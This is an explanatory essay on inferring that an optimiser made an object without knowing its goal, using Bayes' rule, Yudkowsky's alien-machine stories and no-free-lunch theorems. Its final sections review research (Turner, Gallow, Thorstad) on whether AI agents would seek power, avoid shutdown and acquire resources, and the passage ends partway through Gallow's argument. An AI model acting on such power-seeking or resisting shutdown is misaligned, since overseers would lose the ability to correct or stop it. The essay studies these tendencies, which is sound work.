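# Inferring optimisers and their goals from the things they produce

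## What is the argument from an unknown machine to its makers?

People often infer a maker from a product. An archaeologist who finds a chipped stone may conclude that a person shaped it, and only much later work out what it was for. Astronomers who search for technology beyond Earth hope to make the same kind of inference from a signal or a structure. Philosophers have disputed a similar argument for centuries, that the order of nature shows the work of God. These cases all raise a narrower question: can an object alone give an observer good reason to think that something made it for a purpose, if the observer knows nothing about that purpose?

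Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, argues that we can recognise that a machine was designed without knowing its purpose. He makes the case with two stories about travellers. In one, from a blog post of 7 November 2008 that readers later revisited in the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence*, a traveller lands on an alien planet and finds a machine of shining chrome. Its gears turn fast and mesh without slipping. Heavy currents run through its cables, which turn out to be superconductors, meaning they carry electricity without resistance. They work at high temperatures and bend easily. The traveller can't even guess what the machine does, but it seems plain that somebody built it.

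In the other story, from Arbital's explanatory article *Instrumental convergence* (about 2016), the traveller finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. She cannot say whether its builders were making cars or computers, but she can think of a reason for each part. Efficient manufacturing may well involve moving materials from where they are mined to where they are used, and pipes would do that. The best size and position for a pipe will stay the same for a long time, so a builder would want a hard material that keeps its shape. Many operations consume energy, and a superconducting cable looks like a good way to deliver it. None of these reasons depends on what the structure was for.

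Both stories rely mainly on the cable. Yudkowsky (2008) had already used it by itself in *Optimization*, a post that came out two months before the chrome machine appeared. He remarked that an observer can recognise such a cable as an amazingly good solution to the problem of generating electricity in one place and using it in another, without any idea of what the electricity powers.

### Optimisers, products, means and final goals

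An *optimiser* is any process that selects outcomes ranking high by some standard. It need not be a mind. Natural selection qualifies because it retains the variants that reproduce best, and in the discussion under *Optimization* Yudkowsky explained that he used the term "optimization processes" partly to include it. He also had in mind large collective efforts, such as building a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. A *designer* is an optimiser that represents its goal and plans towards it. The *product* is the object, structure or trace that an optimiser leaves behind. In the stories, the traveller has only the product as evidence because the builders are absent.

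A *final goal* is what an optimiser pursues for its own sake, and a *means* is a strategy, part or material that it uses to serve some further goal. Arbital illustrates the difference with airline passengers, who buy tickets because they want to get somewhere. Somebody who saw that everyone on the plane had a ticket might wrongly conclude that people on planes are especially fond of buying tickets. The builders on the distant planet may likewise not value cables for their own sake.

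### The puzzle of the unknown target

The traveller's confidence looks odd given Yudkowsky's own account of optimisation, which defines optimising as hitting a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. *Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which consists of roughly 10^29 atoms. Only a minute fraction of the ways of arranging those atoms would produce a car of any kind. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave it broken. The Corolla is optimised in the sense that it belongs to a tiny set of arrangements at least as good as itself. But "good" here means good by a human driver's standard, and a different standard would pick out a different set.

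The traveller does not have the builders' standard, so it is unclear what she recognises when she singles out the machine. The exact arrangement of atoms in a clump of dirt was also extremely improbable, since it is one among an immense number. If she has no way to rank arrangements, she seems to have no more reason to marvel at the machine than at the dirt or a passing cloud.

Inventing a standard to fit an outcome does not help show that the outcome was optimised. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) considers thirty coin tosses that give a random-looking string of heads and tails. The chance of getting exactly that string was less than one in a billion. If an observer may freely suppose a mind that wanted that string and brought it about, every outcome becomes a feat of optimisation. The economist Robin Hanson raised this difficulty in the first comment under *Optimization*,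 saying that one can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference unless one starts with a narrow enough view of what the preferences might be. He found it interesting that this does not seem to cause much trouble in practice.

Yudkowsky replied that talking about preferences is useful only when beliefs about them make some outcomes more surprising than others in advance. The mind behind the coin fails that test because nobody could have named its favourite string before the coin fell, and supposing that it exists doesn't help predict the next thirty tosses. The argument has to show that the superconducting cable is different, in that an observer could have expected something like it from a builder before knowing what the builder wanted.

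### Bayes' rule and a footprint

Comparing how surprising a thing is under two explanations requires a little probability theory. A convenient example comes from David Hume's *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State*, which discusses what one can conclude from a single footprint on the sea-shore.

Suppose a walker wonders whether anyone has crossed a certain stretch of beach since the last tide. Before looking at the sand she thinks the odds are 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. This is her *prior*. Then she sees the clear print of a foot. The *likelihood* of the print, on a given hypothesis, is the probability of finding it if that hypothesis is true. Say, with invented numbers, that a person crossing the beach would leave a print still visible now six times in ten, and that wind, water and stray objects would produce such a shape on an empty beach one time in a thousand. The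 *likelihood ratio* is the first of these numbers divided by the second, 0.6 / 0.001, or 600. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior odds, meaning the odds after seeing the evidence, are 600 × 1/4, or 150 to 1, so the walker can be more than 99% sure that someone passed. On a remote island where the prior odds were 1 to 10,000, the same print would raise the probability to just under 6%. Low prior odds have the same effect in medical testing. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.5% of people and a test that detects 99% of cases but gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by about 50, but the patient still has only about a one in five chance of being ill.

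The rule needs both likelihoods, and leaving one out leads to mistakes. In an example from Orloff and Bloom, two people leave blood at the scene of a crime, one of type O, which 60% of the local population have, and one of type AB, which only 1% have. Oliver, a suspect, has type O. If Oliver was there, the other person must have been type AB, which has a probability of 0.01. If two unknown people were there, the probability of one O and one AB is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 0.83, so the blood counts slightly in Oliver's favour even though some of it matches his type. For a suspect of type AB, the same calculation gives a ratio of 50. A trace that fits a hypothesis is no evidence for it if the rival hypothesis fits at least as well. For example, the hard, round grains of a beach would suit a maker who wanted durable beads, but surf grinds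 sand into that shape without any maker.

The opposite mistake is to look only at how improbable a thing would be by chance. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that Yudkowsky's measure makes this mistake easy. Suppose one knew that any optimiser in the area would hit a target no larger than one part in 2^100. A result that chance would equal once in 1,024 tries would then be evidence against an optimiser, because chance would occasionally do that well and an optimiser would always do better. The objection is sound. The rarity of superconducting cable in nature is therefore not enough to show that it had a builder. One also needs some idea of how probable the cable would be if a builder were at work.

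### The answer in outline

With these tools the traveller's reasoning comes out roughly as follows.

1. A large share of the goals that an optimiser might have call for moving energy from place to place with little loss.
2. A flexible superconducting cable does that very well.
3. So if an optimiser was at work, a cable of this sort is not very surprising, even to someone who does not know the final goal.
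4. Unguided physics very seldom produces such a cable.
5. So the likelihood ratio strongly favours an optimiser, and unless the prior odds were extremely low, the traveller should conclude that there was one.

If the premises are true, this removes the puzzle, because the traveller no longer needs to know the builders' final standard. She ranks the cable by how well it carries current, and she has reason to think that many kinds of builders would rank it the same way. Arbital's example is making diamonds and making paperclips. These goals have almost nothing in common, yet the best way to deliver energy to a diamond factory is probably much the same as the best way to deliver it to a paperclip factory.

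Premise 1 assumes that the builders' goals have some order. A builder whose wishes changed at random across time and place would have little use for a durable cable. Premise 3 is also easy to overstate. Nobody knows whether superconducting cable is the best possible way to transport energy, as Arbital acknowledges, and builders far ahead of human engineering might use something else. The likelihood of this particular cable could therefore be quite low even if there were builders. The argument still works if the likelihood without builders is very much lower. For example, a chance of one in a thousand with builders and one in a billion without them gives a ratio of a million.

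The traveller has gears and pipes as well as cable. According to Orloff and Bloom, the traveller can multiply in a further ratio for each only if, under each hypothesis separately, one piece of evidence does not make another more or less probable. This condition may well fail on a strange planet. If some unknown process of crystal growth could produce the cable, perhaps it could produce the gears too, and then finding the gears after the cable would add rather little evidence.

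### An optimiser, a designer, a goal

The traveller in the stories says that aliens built the thing. Three claims are easily confused here: that an optimiser was at work, that the optimiser was a designer, and that the designer had some particular final goal. The second and third each include the claim before and add something to it, so they can't be more probable than that claim, and they need evidence of their own. Yudkowsky allows for part of this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he treats evidence as a kind of fuel. An observer burns some of it to establish that there is an optimiser, some to work out its target and some to estimate its power. The remaining evidence should then be easier to predict than it was before, or the observer has gained nothing by supposing an optimiser. A speaker in Hume's dialogue makes a similar distinction about the footprint. Considered alone, the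 print proves only that some figure of that shape pressed into the sand. To infer that the sea has washed away a second print, one must already know that human beings have two feet.

For the bare claim that an optimiser was at work, the rival explanation is unguided physics, and the cable tells heavily against it.

The cable's usefulness does little to show that the optimiser was a designer, because natural selection also favours good solutions to practical problems. Electric eels generate current, and nerves carry signals. In answer to creationists, *Optimization* stresses that selection builds complicated structures by keeping chance mutations that happen to work, so the structures need not have come together all at once. Yudkowsky is not careful about this distinction in his stories. He speaks of alien intelligence when discussing the chrome machine, but only of optimisation when discussing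 the cable by itself. Readers of *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence* noticed the gap. One imagined alien "bees" that make metal gears and assemble the machines by instinct, and suggested that such machines should all look rather alike. Another proposed asking whether the materials take far more heat to produce than the surroundings supply, since living things on Earth use metals but do not smelt them. These proposed tests require facts about other machines and the planet, which the traveller cannot learn from how well one cable works.

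The designer's final goal is even harder to infer, because a designer might have wanted many things and the cable is hardly better evidence for one than for another. If makers of diamonds and makers of paperclips would be equally likely to string up such a cable, the likelihood ratio between the two goals is 1, and seeing the cable doesn't change their relative odds. The cable's usefulness for nearly any purpose makes it good evidence of an optimiser but poor evidence of what the optimiser wanted. If the traveller is 99% sure there was an optimiser, and 90% sure that any optimiser here was a designer, she is about 89% sure there was a designer. If she can then think of a hundred equally plausible final goals, and the cable is equally good evidence for each, each gets less than 1%.

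She can infer the cable's immediate purpose, which was to carry current. To learn what the builders ultimately wanted, she would have to find something that few goals require. If every pipe led to a press that squeezed carbon into diamond, diamonds would be a much better guess at their goal than paperclips. Even then, the builders might have wanted the diamonds to make cutting tools.

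## How can evidence point to an optimiser whose goal is unknown?

The cable is evidence for builders only if builders would have been fairly likely to make it. The traveller doesn't know their goal, but she can estimate that likelihood by averaging over the goals they might have had. She judges how likely the cable would be under each goal and gives more weight to the more probable goals.

### Averaging over goals

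Write O for the hypothesis that an optimiser was at work, X for the means that the traveller has found, and Y for a possible final goal. Assume that her list of goals is complete and that the optimiser has exactly one of them. (Builders who want both diamonds and paperclips count as having a separate, combined goal.) The probability that the optimiser has goal Y and also uses X is P(Y | O) × P(X | Y, O), where the upright bar means "given". These cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add up:

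P(X | O) = Σ P(X | Y, O) × P(Y | O)

The sum runs over every goal Y. The weights P(Y | O) are the prior over goals, and they add up to 1. Nobody can list everything an alien might want, so the list needs a last entry, with its own weight, for all the goals the traveller hasn't thought of. Dividing the sum by P(X | not O), the likelihood of X without an optimiser, gives the likelihood ratio.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the same sum to behaviour, whereas the traveller has only a product. In the paper's test, a triangle moves around a small grid that contains four coloured balloons. The "agent" hypothesis is that the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, with a weight of a quarter on each. The "device" hypothesis is that it merely reacts to its last move and to whatever is in the cell ahead. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was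 roughly 900 times more probable on the agent hypothesis. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than a hundred million to one. When it took a hundred random steps, the device hypothesis got a probability of 92% and the agent hypothesis 8%. The experimenters chose the paths themselves, so the test illustrates the calculation but doesn't show that it works on agents outside the experiment. The test also bears on Robin Hanson's worry that some preference will explain any behaviour, because with only four possible goals and a fixed weight on each, the agent hypothesis explained some paths badly.

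The likelihood ratio is large only if the goals that would lead an optimiser to produce X have a reasonable share of the prior, and X is rare where no optimiser is at work. Heaviness meets the first condition but not the second. Builders with almost any large-scale goal would make something heavy, but cliffs are heavy too. If nine in ten builders' structures and nine in ten natural formations would weigh as much as the object in question, the ratio is 1 and the weight is no evidence of an optimiser. The exact arrangement of atoms in a clump of dirt meets the second condition but not the first. It would almost never occur again naturally, but almost no goal would lead an optimiser to produce it.

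The first condition requires more than that a superconducting cable would help with most goals, because P(X | Y, O) is the probability that an optimiser with goal Y would actually use X, and it might have a better option. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would help someone get to San Francisco, but she is unlikely to buy it if somebody else sells one for $400. A few goals that rule out the cable make little difference. Builders who wanted to make paperclips without using any superconductors would never string one up, so their goal adds zero to the sum, but this lowers the average only in proportion to that goal's weight.

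### The cable in numbers

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the builders had one of four equally probable goals: making diamonds, making paperclips, running computers or keeping a city warm. Let the likelihood of a superconducting cable under these goals be 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

P(X | O) = (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.3

Suppose also that unguided nature would produce such a cable with probability one in a billion, and that before seeing it the traveller put the odds of an optimiser at 1 to 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by one billionth, or 300 million. Multiplying by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 30,000 to 1. She can be almost certain that an optimiser made the cable, though the cable barely shifts the odds between the four goals.

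The table shows what happens when one input changes.

| Change | Likelihood with an optimiser | Likelihood without one | Prior odds | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1 in a billion | 1 to 10,000 | 30,000 to 1 |
| All the weight on the goal that least needs a cable | 0.2 | 1 in a billion | 1 to 10,000 | 20,000 to 1 |
| 99% of the weight on other goals, which never call for a cable | 0.003 | 1 in a billion | 1 to 10,000 | 300 to 1 |
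| A much less likely optimiser | 0.3 | 1 in a billion | 1 to 100 million | 3 to 1 |
| Nature makes cables more often | 0.3 | 1 in a million | 1 to 10,000 | 30 to 1 |
| Nature makes them more often still | 0.3 | 1 in a thousand | 1 to 10,000 | 3 to 100 |

The traveller can leave the goal open because the average stays between 0.2 and 0.4 however she weights the four goals. Her conclusion holds even if she has overlooked nearly all the goals that builders might have and none of the overlooked goals requires a cable.

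The prior odds and the likelihood without an optimiser matter much more, because they could be wrong by much larger factors. The one-in-a-billion figure is the most fragile. It rests on the traveller's reasoning about what physics and chemistry can do, not on a survey of a billion lifeless planets, and if that reasoning contains a mistake, the true figure may be very different. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which discusses assessments of the danger from particle physics experiments, argues that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Suppose the traveller is 99% sure of her reasoning, and that if it is mistaken, nature makes such cables with a probability of one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the probability that the cables arose without an optimiser. That is ten thousand times her original figure,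 and it lowers the posterior odds from 30,000:1 to 3:1. Studying the planet's geology would therefore improve her conclusion more than thinking harder about what aliens want.

She must also know whether one in a billion is the chance of a natural cable at one particular spot or anywhere on the planet. If it is the chance at one spot, and the planet has a billion such spots, each independent of the rest, then the chance of a natural cable somewhere on the planet is about 63%. A traveller who searched everywhere and reports the one striking thing she found has to use the chance for the whole planet.

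### Superconductors without builders

Superconductors do occur in nature. *Superconductivity found in meteorites* (Wampler, Thiemens and colleagues, 2020) reports superconducting alloys of lead, tin and indium in two meteorites. Ivan Schuller, a physicist on the team, called natural superconductivity extremely unusual in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Scientists Observe Superconductivity in Meteorites*, and the team knew of only one earlier report, in the mineral covellite. Another mineral, the rhodium sulfide miassite, superconducts only within about 5.4 kelvin of absolute zero, yet this is the highest limit for any natural mineral according to *Abnormal Normal State and Pressure-driven Reentrant Superconductivity in the Heavy d-electron Superconductor* (2025). *Unconventional nodal superconductivity in miassite Rh17S15* (2023) describes natural miassite as rounded specks no more than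 a tenth of a millimetre across, but its own measurements are of a synthetic version.

If the traveller described her find only as "a superconductor", one in a billion would be far too low an estimate of the chance that nature would produce one. But she found a flexible material that superconducts at high temperatures and forms long cables carrying heavy currents through a structure. None of the natural examples comes close. Each detail also makes the find less likely given an optimiser, since builders might have used stiff cables or none at all. A detail strengthens her case only if nature is less likely than builders to produce it.

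One reader of Yudkowsky's post about the chrome machine suggested that we could infer design without considering goals, whenever nobody can see how a thing could arise naturally. Embaid (2022) reasons similarly in *The Puzzle of Meteoritic Minerals Heideite and Brezinaite*, a preprint about two metal sulfides found in meteorites but not naturally on Earth. Chemists first made the basic compound of heideite in 1968, six years before anyone identified the mineral in a meteorite. Both minerals probably have layered structures like those of known iron-based superconductors, though nobody has yet shown that they superconduct. There is no established recipe for their exact compositions, and a related chromium-rich sulfide takes on the same crystal structure only after treatment at high temperature and tens of thousands of atmospheres of pressure. Embaid therefore asks whether the minerals could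 be technosignatures (physical traces of alien technology), but concedes that natural processes not yet understood might produce them.

That concession matters because "no known natural route" describes what chemists know so far, and the likelihood without an optimiser has to include routes they haven't found. Violent conditions also aren't unusual in space, and one of the two meteorites that Wampler and colleagues studied underwent heavy shocks as it formed. The likelihood with an optimiser is low too, because few goals that one can think of call for grains of iron-titanium sulfide inside a meteorite. So the likelihood ratio might not be high even if the minerals were very rare in nature.

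### Why metal, gears and cables serve many goals

The traveller needs a reason to expect builders with different goals to use the same parts. Yudkowsky offers one for each part of the chrome machine. His reason for the metal is much the same as the reason for the hard pipes on the distant planet. A builder whose aim stays the same for a long time can use parts that keep their shape, whatever the aim is.

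Gears transmit mechanical force. Yudkowsky presumes that it is cheaper to generate force in one central place than in many small ones, in which case the builder has to distribute it. A builder may also need to trade speed for turning power. These needs arise whatever the force is finally used for, so gears appear in many human machines. Most shapes that turn against each other would fail to mesh or would fly apart, so gears that run smoothly belong to a small set of arrangements. An observer can identify that set without knowing what the machine is for.

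The cable solves the same problem for electricity, and its usefulness depends on the same assumption. If the builders' technology let every workshop easily generate its own power, cables between them would be of little use. Yudkowsky grants that these problems are not universal. He claims only that they recur across a wide range of orderly goals, which is enough for the average.

Two decades earlier, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had argued along similar lines in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He thought humans and aliens could talk to each other because they would think in similar ways. One of his reasons was that all problem-solvers face the same ultimate limits of space, time and materials. A mind needs some concept of a thing to manage space and materials, and some concept of a goal to manage time. His other reason, which he called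 sparseness, was that very simple ideas have no close variants. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had worked through the first few thousand Turing machines, which are very simple formal models of a computer. Some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches among simple processes will find arithmetic early, and that it will be the same arithmetic as everyone else's.

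Minsky's point about limits also applies to the traveller's cable. Builders have to deal with distance and the loss of energy in ordinary wires whatever their goals, so the likelihoods under different goals should be similar. Sparseness, if it extended to engineering, would make them more similar by leaving builders few good solutions to choose between. But a cable is much more complicated than counting, and Minsky expected sparseness to fail where complicated things allow many alternatives. He called his arguments "very weak", and allowed that they might apply only to relatively early stages of a mind's evolution, while it is still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. His limits therefore support the general claim that builders will move energy about, but give much less support to the claim the traveller needs, which is that they will do so with this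 sort of cable.

### Goals without order

All these reasons assume that the builders' goals have some structure. To see how much depends on this, suppose matter could form only a cable, a heap of dust or a puddle. The builders may rank these three arrangements in any of six orders, and the traveller thinks all six equally probable. This is a symmetric prior, since swapping the dust and the cable changes no probability. Each arrangement comes first in two of the six orders, so builders who make whatever they like best have a one in three chance of making each.

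The same reasoning applies to real matter, which has an immense number of possible arrangements. Under a symmetric prior over goals, the probability that an optimiser produces a cable is the fraction of all arrangements that are cables. Suppose that fraction is one in 10^30, and that nature produces a cable one time in a billion. A cable is then far more likely to come from nature than from such an optimiser, so finding one would be strong evidence against the optimiser. This result assumes that goals rank whole arrangements directly. If goals concern only end results, and many end results need the same preparation, even random goals may share some means.

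Yudkowsky's example of disorder is an alien whose goals change randomly at every tick of the clock. He compares these goals to the snow on a television screen. The alien couldn't achieve them, and an onlooker couldn't tell if it did.

He draws a parallel with the "no free lunch" theorems in computer science. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) explains how these apply to search. A search method tries points one at a time to find where an unknown function is highest. If every possible function is equally probable, no method does better on average than any other, so one that always climbs uphill takes as long to find the peak as one that always goes downhill. The theorem holds exactly when a function remains equally probable however its values are shuffled among the points. The example of the cable, the dust and the puddle has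 the same symmetry.

Related theorems deal with learning from data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) traces them to Hume's problem of induction, the question of why the past should be any guide to the future. It describes a statistician who tries to avoid all bias by treating every function as equally probable. If there are n places and k possible values at each, there are k^n functions. After the statistician has seen the values at m places, k^(n−m) functions remain, all still equally probable, and every possible next value occurs in the same number of them, so she has learned nothing about what comes next. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates this with someone who, after a thousand years of blue skies, thinks a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one.

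These theorems don't prove that alien goals are unrecognisable. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) stresses, the proofs need a very strong assumption that there is no structure to find, such as a uniform distribution. The parallel with builders is also loose, because the search methods in the theorems aren't given the function in advance, while a designer presumably knows what it wants. The traveller would likewise be making a strong assumption by treating all goals alike, even though doing so seems modest.

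### What an ordered prior adds

An ordered prior gives extra weight to goals that have short descriptions and are stable over time and place. Yudkowsky gives the example of aliens who repeatedly make cheesecake in many places. A sensible observer concludes that they like cheesecake, not that the pattern is a coincidence.

Very little order is enough to get this result. Suppose there are 100 dishes, and the observer is 99% sure that the aliens pick one at random each day. She gives the other 1% to the possibility that they make the same dish every day, but has no idea which dish it would be. Then she sees three cheesecakes in a row. The probability of this is one in 100 if the aliens always make the same dish, and one in a million if they pick at random. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 99 by the ratio of these probabilities, 10,000, gives odds of about 100 to 1 that they always make the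 same dish. If she had started by giving that possibility a probability of zero, no number of cheesecakes would have changed her mind.

One can also build a preference for short descriptions into the weights. Everitt and colleagues give each function a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that produces it. If the traveller weighted goals this way, a goal that took 20 bits to specify would get about a thousand times the weight of one that took 30. They argue that one can arrive at this rule without setting out to favour simplicity. If a program generated the function and coin tosses chose the program's bits, simple functions would get more weight because the tosses are more likely to produce a short program. The weights depend on the programming language, however. They prove that some search methods now beat others on average, but that no computable method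 can do much better than random. An ordered prior therefore removes the symmetry that made the cable as unlikely as everything else, but the figure of 0.3 still has to come from engineering.

Arbital uses programs to define more exactly when most goals call for a particular means. It treats every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in a simple programming language as a utility function, meaning a rule that scores outcomes. It then discards any function that would take unrealistically long to compute or is too irregular for anyone to search for a good plan. X counts as a convergent means if at least 90% of the remaining functions seem to imply best plans that include X.

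Giving equal weight to every program of up to 1,000 bits favours simple goals, even though about half of those programs are the full 1,000 bits long, because many long programs do the same job. If the language lets a program ignore its later bits, a goal that needs only 30 bits will turn up in about one in a billion of the 1,000-bit programs, while a goal that needs every bit may turn up in just one of them.

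Nobody has carried out the count. Arbital relies on an intuitive judgement about what the functions would imply and calls the 90% threshold arbitrary, so the recipe makes the claim clearer without providing evidence for it. A much lower threshold would be enough for the traveller, since she needs only a high likelihood ratio. A high threshold makes more sense for predicting what an unknown optimiser will do, because a prediction with a one in a hundred chance of being right would be little use.

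### Whether the observer supplies the order

A sceptic may object that the traveller recognises the machine only because she began by assuming that builders have orderly goals. The triangle on the grid shows how much such assumptions can matter. In one run, it headed for one balloon and then turned aside to another. When Orseau and colleagues used a prior that allowed an agent only a single goal throughout, the path was about a trillion times more probable on the device hypothesis. When they changed only the prior, to allow occasional changes of goal, the same path favoured the agent hypothesis by hundreds of trillions to one.

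Yudkowsky accepts the premise of the complaint. He argues that someone who claims to have no hypothesis about the aliens' goals still has an ordered prior, and that without one she would recognise nothing. But the inference isn't circular, because the prior is only that builders, if there are any, tend to have orderly goals. The traveller could have held the same prior and found only gravel. The sceptic needs a similar assumption, because any claim about what unguided nature usually does relies on past regularities continuing. Someone who gave every possible future equal weight could make no such claim.

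The traveller also doesn't have to be sure that the builders' goals were orderly. If she gives that only a 1% chance, and thinks that disorderly builders would never make a cable, the likelihood of the cable given an optimiser falls from 0.3 to 0.003, but the posterior odds are still 300 to 1 in favour of an optimiser.

The complaint has more force against the kind of order she assumes. A goal that takes few words in a human language may take many in an alien one, and the reverse. If she favours goals that seem simple to her, she may leave out most of what aliens want. This does limited harm if the unfamiliar goals also involve moving energy, because the cable is then about as likely as before, but great harm if they don't. Her confidence therefore depends on a judgement that the need for energy isn't confined to goals humans find natural. Minsky's argument about shared limits is her best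 support for that judgement.

### Bombs and good design

Another reader objected that nobody can tell whether a thing is well designed without guessing its function. A bomb, for example, is supposed to fly apart. If the gears in the chrome machine were supposed to do the same, holding together would be a sign of bad design, so anyone who praises them for meshing is already guessing what they are for.

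The objection is right about the machine as a whole. The traveller can't say whether it does its job well, because she doesn't know the job. She has also guessed that the gears are for passing on force. But she can make that guess without guessing the final goal, and she doesn't have to be certain of it. In the sum, builders who wanted everything to fly apart are one more entry in the list of goals. Suppose they have a tenth of the weight and would never make gears that mesh. If the likelihood of meshing gears under the other goals averages 0.3, including these builders lowers the overall likelihood to 0.27, which makes almost no difference to the odds.

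Bombs are also less of an exception than they seem. A bomb has to stay intact until it goes off, so its maker needs a casing that keeps its shape and a trigger that works reliably. A traveller who found an unexploded bomb might well recognise those parts while misjudging the bomb's purpose. If she arrived after the explosion, she would find scattered fragments and might take them for natural debris. She could similarly miss any optimiser whose product contains nothing that many other goals would call for. Failing to find a convergent means is therefore much weaker evidence against an optimiser than finding one is in favour.

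## How often do different goals call for the same means?

The claim that builders with different goals would use the same parts has so far rested on judgements about engineering. Several computer scientists and philosophers have tried to prove something like it. They came to the problem through a debate over whether a very capable AI system would seek power almost regardless of its final goal. They usually imagine an agent whose goal is drawn at random, and work out which choices it would probably make.

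### One outcome against many

Suppose a builder with a stock of bronze can either cast a statue or set up a workshop that will turn the bronze into any one of n other things, of her choice. The values she puts on the n + 1 things are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each thing is equally likely to be her favourite. The statue is her favourite with probability 1/(n + 1), so the workshop is the better option with probability n/(n + 1). That is 2/3 when n is 2, and 0.99 when n is 99.

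This works even if the workshop's products are not especially good. She would prefer the statue to any particular one of them half the time. But the workshop lets her have the best of its n products, so she would choose the statue over the workshop only if she preferred it to every one of them.

Risks and costs weaken the result. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the workshop burns down half the time, leaving her with something worth 0. The probability that she chooses the workshop then halves. With two products it falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and even with 99 products it is just under 1/2.

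Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a means would make many goals easier to achieve. The other is that agents with many different goals would pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The traveller needs the claim about pursuit. Thorstad is attacking a much stronger claim, which the traveller doesn't need, that agents would pursue power to a degree that would be catastrophic for humanity.

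### Turner's theorems about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a far more general version of the workshop result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent acting in an environment, with a finite number of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the final goal. A policy picks an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward after later rewards are weighted by a discount rate, γ. The agent cares almost entirely about the next step when γ is near 0 and becomes more patient as γ approaches 1.

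Their main example is a small map. From the starting state, the agent can go to a dead end, where it stays forever, or it can go left or right, each of which leads to a pair of states. It can settle permanently in either state on the right, but in only one on the left, because the other always sends it back.

If a reward function makes going left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right the best choice, since the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left. So every reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right. The reverse isn't true, because some functions favour right only for its extra place to settle. "Most" reward functions therefore favour right, in the sense that if we shuffle a function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of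 the resulting functions favour right as favour left.

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as the reward per step that an agent could obtain from then on, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. The definition leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't affect. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only receive that state's reward. The state on the right has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. The state on the left where the agent can settle has a POWER between 7/12 and 2/3, depending on γ.

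The general theorem is that certain symmetries of this kind are enough to make optimal policies tend towards states with more POWER. Many environments where something can shut down or destroy the agent have these symmetries, since destruction is like the dead end. In such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, most reward functions also make it optimal to head for the larger set of places where it could end up.

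The tendency appears only if the agent gives some weight to later rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0 and the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, left and right are equally likely to be best, because the agent considers only the next state's reward. This agrees with Yudkowsky's point that durable parts suit builders whose goals last.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that "power is useful" is not true by definition. In one of its examples, the action leading to more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and the alternative with a probability of 2/3. A state can have a high average value and still seldom be the best one to move to, so the theorem depends on the structure of the environment.

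Real builders are unlikely to find the best possible policy, so a theorem limited to optimal agents would be of little use to the traveller. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to a wide range of decision-making procedures, including some that learn from experience and fall well short of the optimum. These procedures must be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings can aim them at different outcomes. Turner adds that the tendency gets stronger when more power is at stake.

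### Gallow's three biases

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He started from a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that agents with a wide range of goals would try to survive, keep their goals unchanged, improve their own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources. The last two matter most to the traveller, because a superconducting cable is technology for delivering a resource.

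Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Each possible world, meaning a complete history of everything that happens, has a score for how well it satisfies her desires. Gallow treats the scores as random and independent. All worlds have the same expected score, and each score is as likely to be a given distance above that average as below it. He then asks whether Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a given act from n options. If she does, he calls the act a convergent means, but only in a very minimal sense. He points out that if someone asks him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to name 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he isn't at all likely to name either.

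Gallow's basic result is that, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however complicated the decision is. Differences appear only when she has more than two options or chooses in stages, and he found three.

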